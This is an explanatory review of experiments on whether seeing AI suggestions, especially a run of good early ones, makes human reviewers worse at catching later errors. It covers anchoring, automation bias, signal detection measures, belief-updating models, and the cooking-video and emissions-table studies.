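# Does exposure to AI suggestions make people worse at catching later errors? Evidence from randomised experiments on anchoring and first impressions

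## What is being asked, and how missed errors are counted

In a growing share of office, medical and data work, an AI proposes an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. For example, radiologists review scans that an AI has marked, and content moderators review posts that an AI has picked out. An AI suggestion is any answer, label or value proposed in this way (data labellers also call it a pre-annotation). The arrangement depends on the reviewer catching the AI's errors, and a common worry is that seeing suggestions makes reviewers worse at this. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments, where chance decides who sees which suggestions. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

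A reviewer is given a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, with one column for 2019 and one for 2020. Above the table she reads that, according to the AI, the 2020 Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions along the value chain, such as business travel) are 533 tonnes. To decide whether that is correct, she compares it with the 2020 figure in the Scope 3 row. If the AI had copied from the 2019 column, it would have proposed 869, which also appears in the table and looks just as plausible. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave ten tables of this kind to 2,784 people.

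### Three effects and their comparison groups

Suppose the reviewer accepts a wrong figure in the ninth table. The AI could have contributed to her mistake in three ways, and an experimenter needs a different comparison group to detect each.

The suggestion may have spoiled her judgement of that same table. With a number already on the screen, perhaps she looked for that number and stopped when she found it. To test this, the experimenter compares her group with people who see the same table without a suggestion and fill in the figure themselves. If those people end up with the right figure more often, the suggestion did harm. The experimenter has to count tables with right and wrong suggestions separately, because right suggestions will probably help, and that could cancel out the harm from wrong ones.

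The damage may instead have come from the earlier tables. Eight correct suggestions in a row may have persuaded her that the AI was reliable, so she only glanced at the ninth. A comparison group without suggestions is little use for testing this, because it differs from her group on the ninth table as well as on the first eight. Both groups must see the same suggestions on the later tables but different ones on the early tables, such as all correct for one group and all wrong for the other. Only the later tables count towards the score, because the early ones are the treatment. Beck and colleagues, for example, scored the last seven of their ten tables. A related design gives everyone the same items and changes only their order. Any difference is then an order effect, called a primacy effect if early items have more influence and a recency effect if late ones do.

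The last possibility, called carryover, is that months of working with the AI have changed how she reads tables, so that she would now do worse even with it switched off. To detect carryover, the experimenter tests everyone without AI and compares people who used it before with people who never had it. Comparing her with her own past performance gives weaker evidence, since practice or boredom could have changed her performance anyway.

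One of these effects can occur without the other. A reviewer might do worse on every table where the suggestion is wrong and still check the tenth table as carefully as the first. So an experiment showing that people follow wrong suggestions doesn't show that earlier suggestions made them check less carefully, although writers on the subject often infer the second claim from the first.

### Anchors, first impressions and automation bias

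Part of the confusion comes from the word "anchoring", which means that the first value people see pulls their later judgement towards it. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that was numbered 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

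An anchor of this sort affects the estimate of one quantity. A first impression is a belief about a source, in this case about how reliable the AI is, based on its first few outputs. When a reviewer sees correct emissions figures for three companies, none of those figures is an anchor for her estimate of a fourth company's emissions. If they affect her fourth judgement at all, they do so by changing her opinion of the AI, and therefore how carefully she checks.

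A sensible person would also treat the two differently. Participants had every reason to think the wheel was random, so any movement towards 65 was a mistake. A run of correct answers is weak evidence that the AI is good at the task. Even a suggestion about the item under review is usually more informative than the wheel. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, compares useful anchors to the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door, which is a fair place to start when bidding for a four-bedroom house. A bidder might adjust too little from that price, but ignoring it would be worse. The wheel result therefore lends some support to the idea that a wrong figure on the screen can distort a judgement of the same figure, but it is no evidence that good early suggestions make a reviewer less vigilant later.

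Automation bias is narrower than either. It means following an automated suggestion that one's own checking would have shown to be wrong. If a reviewer accepts a wrong emissions figure because she doesn't know the accounting rules, the AI did not bias her, since she would have made the same mistake alone.

Researchers on automation usually count two kinds of error under this heading. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to announce it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction against other available information. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied both for NASA, the US space agency. In an experiment that Skitka, in *Automation*, describes, 80 students did a simulated flying task, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. One group had an aid that announced events, and the other did not. On six of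 the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and there the aided group missed 2.44 events on average against 0.18 in the unaided group. Because both groups faced the same six events, the gap is hard to put down to the difficulty of the task. (Over all 100 events the aided group did somewhat better.)

Commission errors were harder to compare. Participants with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The unaided group had no instructions to follow, so it had no comparable figure. Reviewing emissions tables raises the same problem, because someone filling in an empty box has no wrong suggestion to accept. Experiments with an unaided group therefore have to compare how often people get the right answer.

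Skitka's participants also show why researchers separate reliance from trust. Reliance is how far people's decisions follow the AI, which an experimenter can observe, while trust is what people report. On average the participants guessed that the aid's instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Yet they still followed the aid in most of the cases where it was wrong and their gauges would have shown it. These participants were students, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the older research, reports automation bias in both novices and experts, and finds that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

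### Counting right and wrong decisions

A reviewer who can only accept or flag a suggestion has four possible outcomes.

| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Correct decision | Undercorrection |
| **Reviewer flags it** | Overcorrection | Correct decision (error detected) |

Beck and colleagues turn these counts into three rates:

- Accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions flagged) ÷ all suggestions
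- Undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions
- Overcorrection rate = right suggestions flagged ÷ all right suggestions

The error detection rate is 1 minus the undercorrection rate. Other researchers call the same mistakes overreliance (accepting a wrong suggestion) and underreliance (rejecting a right one).

Suppose reviewer A flags 60 per cent of the wrong suggestions and 20 per cent of the right ones, while reviewer B flags 75 per cent of the wrong ones and 35 per cent of the right ones. On detection alone, B looks better, because B misses 25 per cent of the errors and A misses 40 per cent.

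Which reviewer is more accurate, however, depends on how often the AI is right. If half of the suggestions are wrong, A and B are equally accurate, at 70 per cent. If the AI is right nine times in ten, A reaches 78 per cent and B only 66, because B rejects more of the correct suggestions. If the AI is wrong nine times in ten, B leads by 74 to 62. The reviewers behave the same way in all three cases, so an accuracy figure reflects the mix of right and wrong suggestions that the experimenter chose, as well as the reviewer's skill.

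### Sensitivity and the flagging threshold

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from her flagging threshold, which the rates above combine. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Each suggestion raises some amount of doubt in the reviewer. Wrong suggestions raise more doubt on average, but some wrong figures look fine and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong suggestions lie on this scale of doubt, and so how well she can tell them apart. The flagging threshold is the amount of doubt she needs before she calls a suggestion wrong.

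Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer flags (her hits) and F the share of right suggestions that she flags (her false alarms). Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d', is sensitivity, and it is 0 when the reviewer cannot tell wrong suggestions from right ones. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, which is positive for a reviewer who leans towards accepting and negative for one who leans towards flagging.

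For reviewer A, d' is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. For reviewer B, it is 0.674 − (−0.385), or about 1.06. They are almost equally good at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, but B flags suggestions more often.

| Reviewer | Wrong suggestions flagged | Right suggestions flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| B | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| C | 60% | 35% | 0.64 | 0.07 |

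Suppose that B, after a morning of good suggestions, detects only 60 per cent of errors in the afternoon. B may have become like A, who needs more doubt before flagging anything and so also rejects fewer good suggestions. Or B may have become like C, who flags correct suggestions as often as before but is worse at picking out the wrong ones. Detection falls by the same amount in both cases, but C may have stopped reading the tables properly, while A may have adjusted reasonably to an AI that is usually right. Whether A's adjustment is a good one depends on how often the AI errs from then on, and on how much worse a missed error is than a needless correction.

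The remedies differ too. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual cause is a change in threshold. They add that remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had dropped. The reverse mistake is to push reviewers to flag more and treat the extra detections as better judgement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this possibility about European law, which requires AI providers to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Providers may find it safest to design systems that encourage overcorrection, which in the terms used here would turn A into B.

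*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that AI recommendations can shift people's decision threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI tools but saw no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. The plain recommendation lowered c, the measure of this threshold, by 0.19 compared with no AI. Because the threshold is for finding a theme, the result doesn't show whether people flagged fewer of the AI's errors.

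The sign of c also depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, so a positive c means reluctance to follow the AI. The study pooled ten datasets and looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and about 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of 0.63. This rough calculation suggests that people distinguished right advice from wrong rather poorly and, in these disagreements, tended to keep their own answer.

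This analysis depends on the formula for d', which assumes that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong suggestions. Accept-or-flag data cannot test those assumptions. If the spreads differ, d' changes even when only the threshold has moved, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that checking whether they differ requires graded confidence ratings. Even if the assumptions hold, small gaps like the one between A and B mean little.

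In a short experiment with only four wrong suggestions to find, a reviewer's detection rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and a perfect score makes z infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total number of trials, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. Researchers can also pool several people's answers before calculating, but this is safe only if those people have similar sensitivity and thresholds.

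## The view that good early suggestions lower a reviewer's guard

After eight correct suggestions in a row, a reviewer has some reason to expect the ninth to be correct too. On this view, that expectation makes her worse at catching errors, because she checks the ninth suggestion less carefully, or reads it more charitably, than she would have after a bad start. If two equally skilled reviewers looked at the same wrong figure, the one who had seen better suggestions earlier would be more likely to accept it. If people do behave this way, an AI's later mistakes on hard items are more dangerous when it has handled the easy items well at the start of a shift.

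Supporters of this view can draw on psychologists' models of how people revise beliefs, an economic model of how people misread evidence, and studies of how operators monitor machines. These suggest different mechanisms, which would affect a reviewer's response to a later error in different ways.

### Early evidence that weighs more

Perhaps the early suggestions simply count for more in her opinion of the AI than the later ones do. The best-known model of such order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). A person starts from a current belief, meets a piece of evidence, and moves the belief up or down:

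Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

For a reviewer, Sₖ is how strongly she believes that the AI is reliable, from 0 to 1, after she has checked k suggestions. Sₖ₋₁ is her belief just before the latest one. (Hogarth and Einhorn call this the anchor, although here it is an opinion of the AI and not a number on the screen.) s(xₖ) is the strength she gives to the new evidence, positive if the suggestion turns out right and negative if wrong. R is the reference point against which she judges that evidence, and the weight wₖ determines how far her belief moves.

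In the simplest version R is 0, so every correct suggestion raises her belief and every wrong one lowers it. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* also describes a version in which R is the minimum strength of evidence that a person finds acceptable, so weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it. A reviewer who expected a brilliant AI might think less of it after a correct but trivial suggestion.

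The weight she gives new evidence depends on her existing opinion of the AI, Sₖ₋₁, which serves as the anchor. The weight is α × Sₖ₋₁ for evidence against the AI and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence in its favour, where α and β are her sensitivities to bad and good news. The higher the anchor, therefore, the more the same piece of contrary evidence lowers her opinion. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe this as one of Hogarth and Einhorn's hypotheses.

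Suppose that a reviewer's trust starts at 0.5, that both sensitivities are 1, and that each suggestion has a strength of 0.4 in one direction or the other. Three right suggestions raise her trust to 0.70, 0.82 and 0.89, and three wrong ones then lower it to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.19. If she sees the wrong ones first, she ends at 0.81. The same six suggestions therefore leave her less trusting after a good start than after a bad one. This recency effect should make her more alert after a good start once the errors begin.

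Experiments on people who judge step by step have mostly found recency too. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) tested the model on auditors. Order made no difference when all the evidence pointed the same way, but it did when the evidence was mixed and the auditors revised their judgement after each item. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with mixed evidence even after training meant to help people understand the task. Pietsch and Messier review the later literature in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (2017) and conclude that studies of financial accounting, auditing and tax generally confirm the recency effect.

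People other than accountants show the same pattern. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants saw a series of beads and estimated which hidden box they came from. After eight beads, their estimates leaned towards the box favoured by the later beads. First experiences sometimes have a lasting effect, as *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* found when people decided how far to risk inflating a balloon, but recent outcomes weakened that effect.

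Hogarth and Einhorn do predict primacy under some conditions. If people give a single judgement at the end of a short series of simple items, the early items tend to dominate. In a long series, people also become less sensitive to new evidence as evidence accumulates. If the reviewer's sensitivities drop from 1 to 0.2 after the third suggestion, the good start leaves her at 0.69 and the bad start at 0.31, so the early suggestions have more influence than the later ones.

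When evidence is too complex to hold in mind, people who have to give only a final judgement fall back on updating item by item, and so show recency rather than primacy. Pietsch and Messier cite an experiment by Kennedy (1993), in which auditors and business students judged whether a company could stay in business. The students, who were unfamiliar with the task, showed recency in their final judgement, but the auditors, who knew it, did not.

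It isn't clear which of these conditions fits a person reviewing AI output. She decides on each suggestion as it comes, but nobody asks her to restate her opinion of the AI each time. Psychologists disagree even about the direction of the effect. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite work by Hastie and Park, who argued that opinions formed as information arrives tend to show primacy and those formed from memory tend to show recency. The belief-adjustment model supports the view best for long sessions, in which a reviewer's sensitivity has time to decline. Beck and colleagues' series of ten emissions tables is short by that standard.

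### Errors that the reviewer misreads

The belief-adjustment model assumes that the reviewer recognises a wrong suggestion as wrong. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag dropped that assumption in *First Impressions Matter* (1999), which models confirmatory bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

In a version fitted to AI review, the AI is either good, meaning right 70 per cent of the time, or poor, meaning right 30 per cent of the time. The reviewer starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is good. She updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplying her odds that the AI is good by 7/3 when she reads a suggestion as right and dividing them by 7/3 when she reads one as wrong. Her only bias is that, when a suggestion goes against her current belief, she misreads it with probability q as supporting that belief, without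 realising it. She reads all other suggestions correctly.

The table follows one reviewer through three right suggestions and then three wrong ones, and adds the belief-adjustment figures for comparison.

| Belief that the AI is good, after suggestion | 1 (right) | 2 (right) | 3 (right) | 4 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 6 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, step by step | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
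| Bayes' rule, nothing misread | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule, fourth suggestion misread | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

A single misreading leaves her belief at 0.84 when the evidence is evenly balanced. If q is one third, she has only a 30 per cent chance of reading all three wrong suggestions correctly, and her final belief averages 0.78. If the wrong suggestions come first, it averages 0.22. An unbiased reviewer would end at 0.50 in either order.

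More evidence may not correct her mistake. Suppose the AI is poor but she has come to think it good. Of every 100 suggestions, about 30 are right and 70 are wrong, and she misreads 23 of the wrong ones. So 53 suggestions seem to confirm her belief and 47 seem to count against it, and on average her mistaken confidence grows. This happens whenever q, the chance that she misreads a suggestion that counts against her belief, is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the chance that a suggestion points towards the truth about the AI. With θ at 0.7, the threshold is about 0.29. Some reviewers will still recover through a lucky run of correct readings, but others never will.

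A reviewer who misreads a wrong AI suggestion as right undercorrects. In this model, after a good start she misses a share q of the errors and accepts all the right suggestions. After a bad start, she catches every error but flags a share q of the right suggestions. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in her flagging threshold than a loss of sensitivity. The basic model also keeps q constant, so one right suggestion is enough to trigger the misreading, and a longer good run only makes the belief harder to reverse. Even a short experiment should therefore be able to detect the effect.

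Rabin and Schrag's model gives the view its clearest support, but it assumes q without explaining what produces it. A reviewer can misread an ambiguous scan much more easily than a figure that either matches a cell in a table or doesn't, provided that she looks at the cell. Also, not every model of confirmation bias favours first impressions. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, researchers often attribute primacy to this bias based on a verbal argument, but a formal model of the bias can produce recency.

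### Attention that goes elsewhere

The reviewer may also stop looking. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, call this complacency. An operator who has found an automated system dependable monitors it less and turns to other work. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review of the older research, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Simple practice does not overcome it. Skitka's students worked under that kind of load, because they had to track a target with a joystick while watching their gauges.

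A reviewer who checks less also learns less about the AI. Suppose the AI gets one suggestion in ten wrong and, after a morning of good suggestions, she checks only one in five and accepts the rest. Fifty suggestions contain five errors on average, of which she finds one. Unless she remembers that she checked only ten, she will think the AI errs once in fifty, which seems to justify checking even less. A good start therefore has a lasting influence even if she correctly judges every suggestion she checks. Her own experience may not correct her, because she doesn't see most of the AI's errors.

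Complacency should reduce a reviewer's sensitivity, since a wrong figure looks just like a right one to somebody who has not opened the table. A complacent reviewer should also behave differently, for example by spending less time on each suggestion and opening fewer documents. Complacency should be weaker in reviewers who have nothing else to do, like many participants in online experiments. Finding no complacency in such people would therefore be weak evidence about a busy nurse or accountant.

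Several of these mechanisms could operate together, as Bond and colleagues point out about primacy effects in general, so a difference in errors after good and bad starts would not be enough to identify which one was responsible.

### The cooking-video experiment

The claim that good first impressions of an AI cause later mistakes goes back to an experiment in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Despite the title, the experiment concerns first impressions of a system, not anchors for particular estimates.

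Participants checked for a fictional restaurant owner whether her staff had followed nine kitchen policies, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week and cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The evidence was 30 cooking videos, six for each working day. To find the relevant ones, participants chose an action, an object and a location from menus, and an AI sorted the videos into those that matched and those that did not. The AI was a working image-recognition model, so its mistakes were real. Participants could watch any video before answering yes or no for each policy.

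The model recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four policies depended on its strengths and four on its weaknesses. The ninth, about washing hands on entering the kitchen, came in the middle as an attention check. Participants were randomly assigned to start with either the policies that depended on the model's strengths or those that depended on its weaknesses. They were also randomly assigned to see explanations or not. The explanations showed the video segments behind the AI's answer, the activities it had detected in them and its confidence in each component.

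Nourani and colleagues recruited 116 students, who took part for course credit. Six failed the attention check, which left 110 in four groups of 26 to 29. Participants who saw the weaknesses first got fewer policies wrong than those who saw the strengths first (F(1,106) = 6.55, partial eta squared 0.058). The partial eta squared means that order accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in errors, once the effects of the explanations are set aside. The gap is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a change in the order of a list.

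Explanations did not reduce errors, and there was no sign that they narrowed the gap between the two orders. The researchers had expected explanations to improve performance and weaken the influence of first impressions.

After the task, participants estimated how accurately the AI detected particular things. Compared with those who had seen its strengths first, participants who had seen its weaknesses first underrated its accuracy on the things it detected well (F(1,106) = 6.24, partial eta squared 0.056) and were less confident in those estimates. Participants also predicted how the AI would classify 12 images. They got about 60 per cent right with or without explanations, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

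Nourani and colleagues infer that people with a good first impression relied on the system more than they should have, which they call automation bias, while people with a bad first impression relied on themselves. They therefore advise designers to introduce a system mainly through its strengths, so that people learn what it can do, but to include some errors and explain them.

This is better evidence than a survey of trust would be, because the order was random, everyone saw the same nine policies, and the outcome was whether people answered correctly.

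### Experts and novices looking at insects

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether the effect of a first impression depends on what people know. Participants looked at 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name supposedly given by an image classifier. In fact, an entomologist on the team supplied the names and highlighted the parts of each picture that justified them. This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which researchers write the outputs that participants believe an AI produced.

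Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong, an accuracy of 47.5 per cent. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five pictures, they rated their trust from 1 to 7. The researchers recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111, of whom 56 were novices and 55 had at least a year of university coursework in entomology.

Order made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy, apparently because they could not tell when it was wrong. Order made a large difference to the experts' trust. Experts who saw the wrong names first reported lower average trust than every other group (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and their trust stayed fairly low after the names became correct. One noticed the improvement but said the early mistakes had been "too scandalous"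 to forgive.

The experts who saw the right names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors came, and 21 of the 28 described this fall in their own words. Of the 27 who began with errors, only 8 said their trust had risen. Another 11 reported strong distrust, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the names had been getting better.

Only the bad impression lasted, which counts against the view. A reviewer who recognises errors, and trusts the AI less when she sees them, soon becomes careful again. The novices trusted the AI too much whatever they saw first, so a good start cannot be the reason. Nourani, King and Ragan suggest that novices might behave like the experts in a task where they could recognise errors. Checking a number against a table is such a task for most people.

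The study also measured trust and perceived accuracy, but neither shows whether participants caught errors. For every picture, participants rated how confident they were that the name was correct. Those ratings could have shown whether experts missed more errors after a good start, but the paper has no analysis of them by order. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

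### What the cooking-video result supports

The 2021 experiment is therefore the main evidence that a good start leads to more mistakes, but there are several gaps in the inference from this result to the claim that a good start makes reviewers miss errors.

The study's error score is the share of all nine policies that a participant answered wrongly, including the policies at the top of the list that were meant to create the first impression. Suppose people who started with strengths made one extra mistake on average. A mistake on the pineapple policy near the end would fit a lowered guard, but a mistake at the start, before any impression had formed, would raise the score by the same amount. These people also reached the hard policies last, so they may have made mistakes because they were tired or in a hurry to finish, whatever they believed about the AI. To separate these possibilities,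 the researchers would have had to report errors by position in the list.

The experiment also had no group with a mixed order, so it cannot show whether early strengths made people careless or early weaknesses made them unusually careful. Participants' beliefs about the AI somewhat support the second explanation. The two groups rated the AI's strengths differently, with the people who had a bad start underrating them, but did not differ significantly in how they rated its weaknesses. If a good start had lowered people's guard by making the AI seem better than it was, one would expect those people to overrate it on pineapples, but the experiment found no sign of that.

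Participants also wrote their own queries, so two people with the same list could see different outputs and different numbers of errors. The researchers relied on people working through the list from the top, as pilot participants had, but the interface did not require it. A wrong answer about a policy could come from trusting a faulty search result, but it could equally come from a badly chosen query or from watching too few videos. The score therefore mixes undercorrection with ordinary mistakes, and automation bias is only one interpretation of it.

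People who had grown complacent and stopped checking should also have finished sooner or searched differently, but the order of the policies had no significant effect on how long people took or how many queries they made per policy. They may have watched fewer videos per search and spent the time some other way, but nothing in the published measures shows this.

Nourani and colleagues support their reading with the finding that, among the 54 participants with explanations, those who saw strengths first reported using the explanations more (F(1,156) = 4.76). This difference can't account for the errors, because the effect of order did not depend on whether people had explanations. The statistical test is also lenient, because each participant rated three kinds of explanation and the analysis treats the resulting 162 ratings as if they came from 162 different people.

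The sample was also small. With 110 people, an observed gap of half a standard deviation is compatible, by a rough calculation, with a true gap of anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations, and small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects. None of the paper's four hypotheses, which concern reliance, people's understanding of the system and the benefits of explanations, predicted an effect of order on mistakes. The researchers found this effect among about ten outcomes that they compared between the two orders. Its p-value, about 0.012, would not be significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. Such corrections are conservative, and the result may well be real, but it needs to be replicated before anyone redesigns a review process around it.

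### The 2022 follow-up

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports the same cooking-video experiment, with the same 110 participants. Parts of the experiment had also appeared in a short conference paper in 2020. The three publications therefore count as one result in favour of the view.

The researchers concede that some of the AI's weaknesses were hard to see. For most searches, the list of videos without a match was longer than the list with one. People could check the matches fairly quickly, but to discover that the AI had missed a pineapple they would have had to look through the longer list. The researchers suspect that this is why the two groups did not differ in how they rated the AI's weaknesses. This is a reasonable answer to the objection based on those ratings, but it raises another problem. If participants overlooked many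 of the AI's errors, those who had the weaknesses first may have formed a milder bad impression than the researchers intended, and it is less clear what produced the difference in mistakes.

They also grant that their findings might not apply to more technical explanations, or to explanations of how a whole system works. They hypothesise that explanations might save effort, because participants who had them needed fewer queries to reach the same accuracy.

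One worry is that a single session of about 20 minutes is weak evidence about working life. In response, the follow-up cites an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021), who followed people through three sessions over six days and changed the AI's accuracy from one session to the next. According to the follow-up, first impressions carried over between sessions, particularly when the system was often wrong. This suggests that impressions can outlast a single sitting, but the experiment studied trust, so it does not show that people caught fewer errors.

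The follow-up mainly adds a conceptual model of how experience shapes people's use of AI. The model divides that experience into the long-term past (expertise, earlier contact with AI, what one has heard from others), the short-term past of the current session, and the present interaction. The present interaction then becomes part of the short-term past and affects what the person does next. In this model, a first impression is an early outcome that influences later ones. Unlike Hogarth and Einhorn's formula or Rabin and Schrag's q, the model has no quantities, so it does not predict how strong the influence will be or how soon it will fade. The follow-up lists how people adjust their picture of a system over time as an open question.

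Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who had to correct a model's errors gradually lost trust in its outputs, which points away from complacency. They suggest that people remember an error they had to fix for longer than an output they merely agreed with. Reviewing AI suggestions usually involves fixing the wrong ones, so it may keep reviewers wary in a way that watching a system does not.

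The follow-up makes stronger claims in its conclusion than its data allow. It says that explanations tempered the overconfidence of people with a good start and led to more accurate ideas about the system. But its results show no significant effect of explanations on mistakes, on estimates of the AI's accuracy or on predictions of its behaviour. It also says that people with a bad start abandoned the tool and tried to do the task without it, although the number of queries did not differ significantly between the two orders.

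The follow-up does not break the error score down by position, so the score still combines early and late errors. Later studies controlled more carefully whether an AI's errors came at the beginning or the end of a task. Beck and colleagues varied only the early suggestions and scored only the later ones, and they found no effect of the first impression among their 2,784 participants.

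## The view that effort and attitude matter more than first impressions

Before collecting any data, Beck and colleagues registered a prediction that people who began with three wrong suggestions would miss a different number of later errors than people who began with three right ones. Instead, missed errors were associated with having to do extra work to flag a suggestion and with having a favourable attitude to AI. On this view, a reviewer judges each suggestion more or less afresh, so a good start with the AI does little harm, while a tiresome correction form or prior enthusiasm for AI does more.

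### Checking work that somebody else has done

The reasoning comes from survey research, where clerks checked one another's work long before AI could do it. Suppose a respondent gives her job as "I look after the machines at a dairy", and a coder assigns it one of several hundred occupation codes. A second coder then checks the work. In what survey researchers call dependent verification, the second coder can see the first one's choice. In independent verification, the second coder sees only the respondent's answer and picks a code, and someone compares the two codes.

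Dependent verification misses many errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which the checking coders missed at least half of the errors. The same researchers tested listing, in which field workers correct an existing list of the homes in an area. The workers added only 81 per cent of the missing homes. Independent verification misses fewer errors, but it costs more, is harder to run and produces errors of its own.

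Reviewing AI suggestions is dependent verification with a machine as the first coder, so reviewers would probably miss many errors even if they hadn't seen a run of good suggestions first.

Lyberg and colleagues trace the problem to four principles from social psychology, and Beck and colleagues used three of them to make predictions about AI. People try to save mental effort, so they should flag fewer suggestions when flagging takes more work. They also rely on shortcuts, such as judging later suggestions by the first few. Early suggestions should therefore affect how often people undercorrect or overcorrect later ones, although the researchers did not predict the direction. Finally, liking or trusting a source can override reasoning, so attitudes to AI should affect how well people review its suggestions.

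The fourth is that people expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume there is a reason behind a mistaken suggestion. Beck and colleagues could not observe that assumption and made no prediction from it. Instead, they added a prediction that paying a bonus for accuracy would discourage shortcuts.

### The emissions experiment

The 2,784 participants were US residents working through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They all saw the same ten tables. The researchers wrote every suggestion themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. This let them decide which tables would have an error.

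Participants first saw three screens of instructions and two worked examples, one with a correct value and one with a wrong value. They then saw three tables. A randomly chosen half saw only correct suggestions on these tables, and the other half saw only wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven scored tables and suggestions in random order. Four of the suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

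The researchers also randomised two other factors. Half of the participants could flag a suggestion with a click, while the others also had to type the correct value. Separately, half were told that the most accurate 10 per cent would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee. Crossing the three factors gave eight groups, so the whole sample could be used to test each factor.

A separate survey a week earlier measured attitudes with six questions about AI and automation on a seven-point scale. Of the 3,187 people who completed it, 1,230 returned for the table task. That was fewer than the researchers had hoped, and they recruited the other 1,554 participants without a survey.

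*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), gives the full regression from an earlier analysis of the experiment. The table below converts some of its coefficients into predicted rates. The first row describes an Asian woman under 35 who was less positive about AI than the median participant and finished among the fastest quarter. Her first three suggestions were correct, she did not have to type corrections, and she was not offered a bonus. Each later row changes one of these details, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

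| | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 32% | 37% |
| First three suggestions wrong | 31% | 37% |
| Has to type the correct value | 34% | 32%* |
| Can win a bonus | 29% | 40% |
| At or above the median in liking AI | 39%* | 35%* |
| In the second-quickest quarter | 21%* | 39% |
| Aged 35 to 54 | 27%* | 39% |

The quality of the first three suggestions hardly changes either rate. Its coefficient for undercorrection, averaged over the groups with and without typing and a bonus, is zero to two decimal places. The simple comparison of groups in the 2025 preprint gave the same result on every measure. Overcorrection was slightly higher after three wrong suggestions, but Beck and colleagues think this may be spurious. Excluding people who gave the same answer to all ten tables did not change the main findings.

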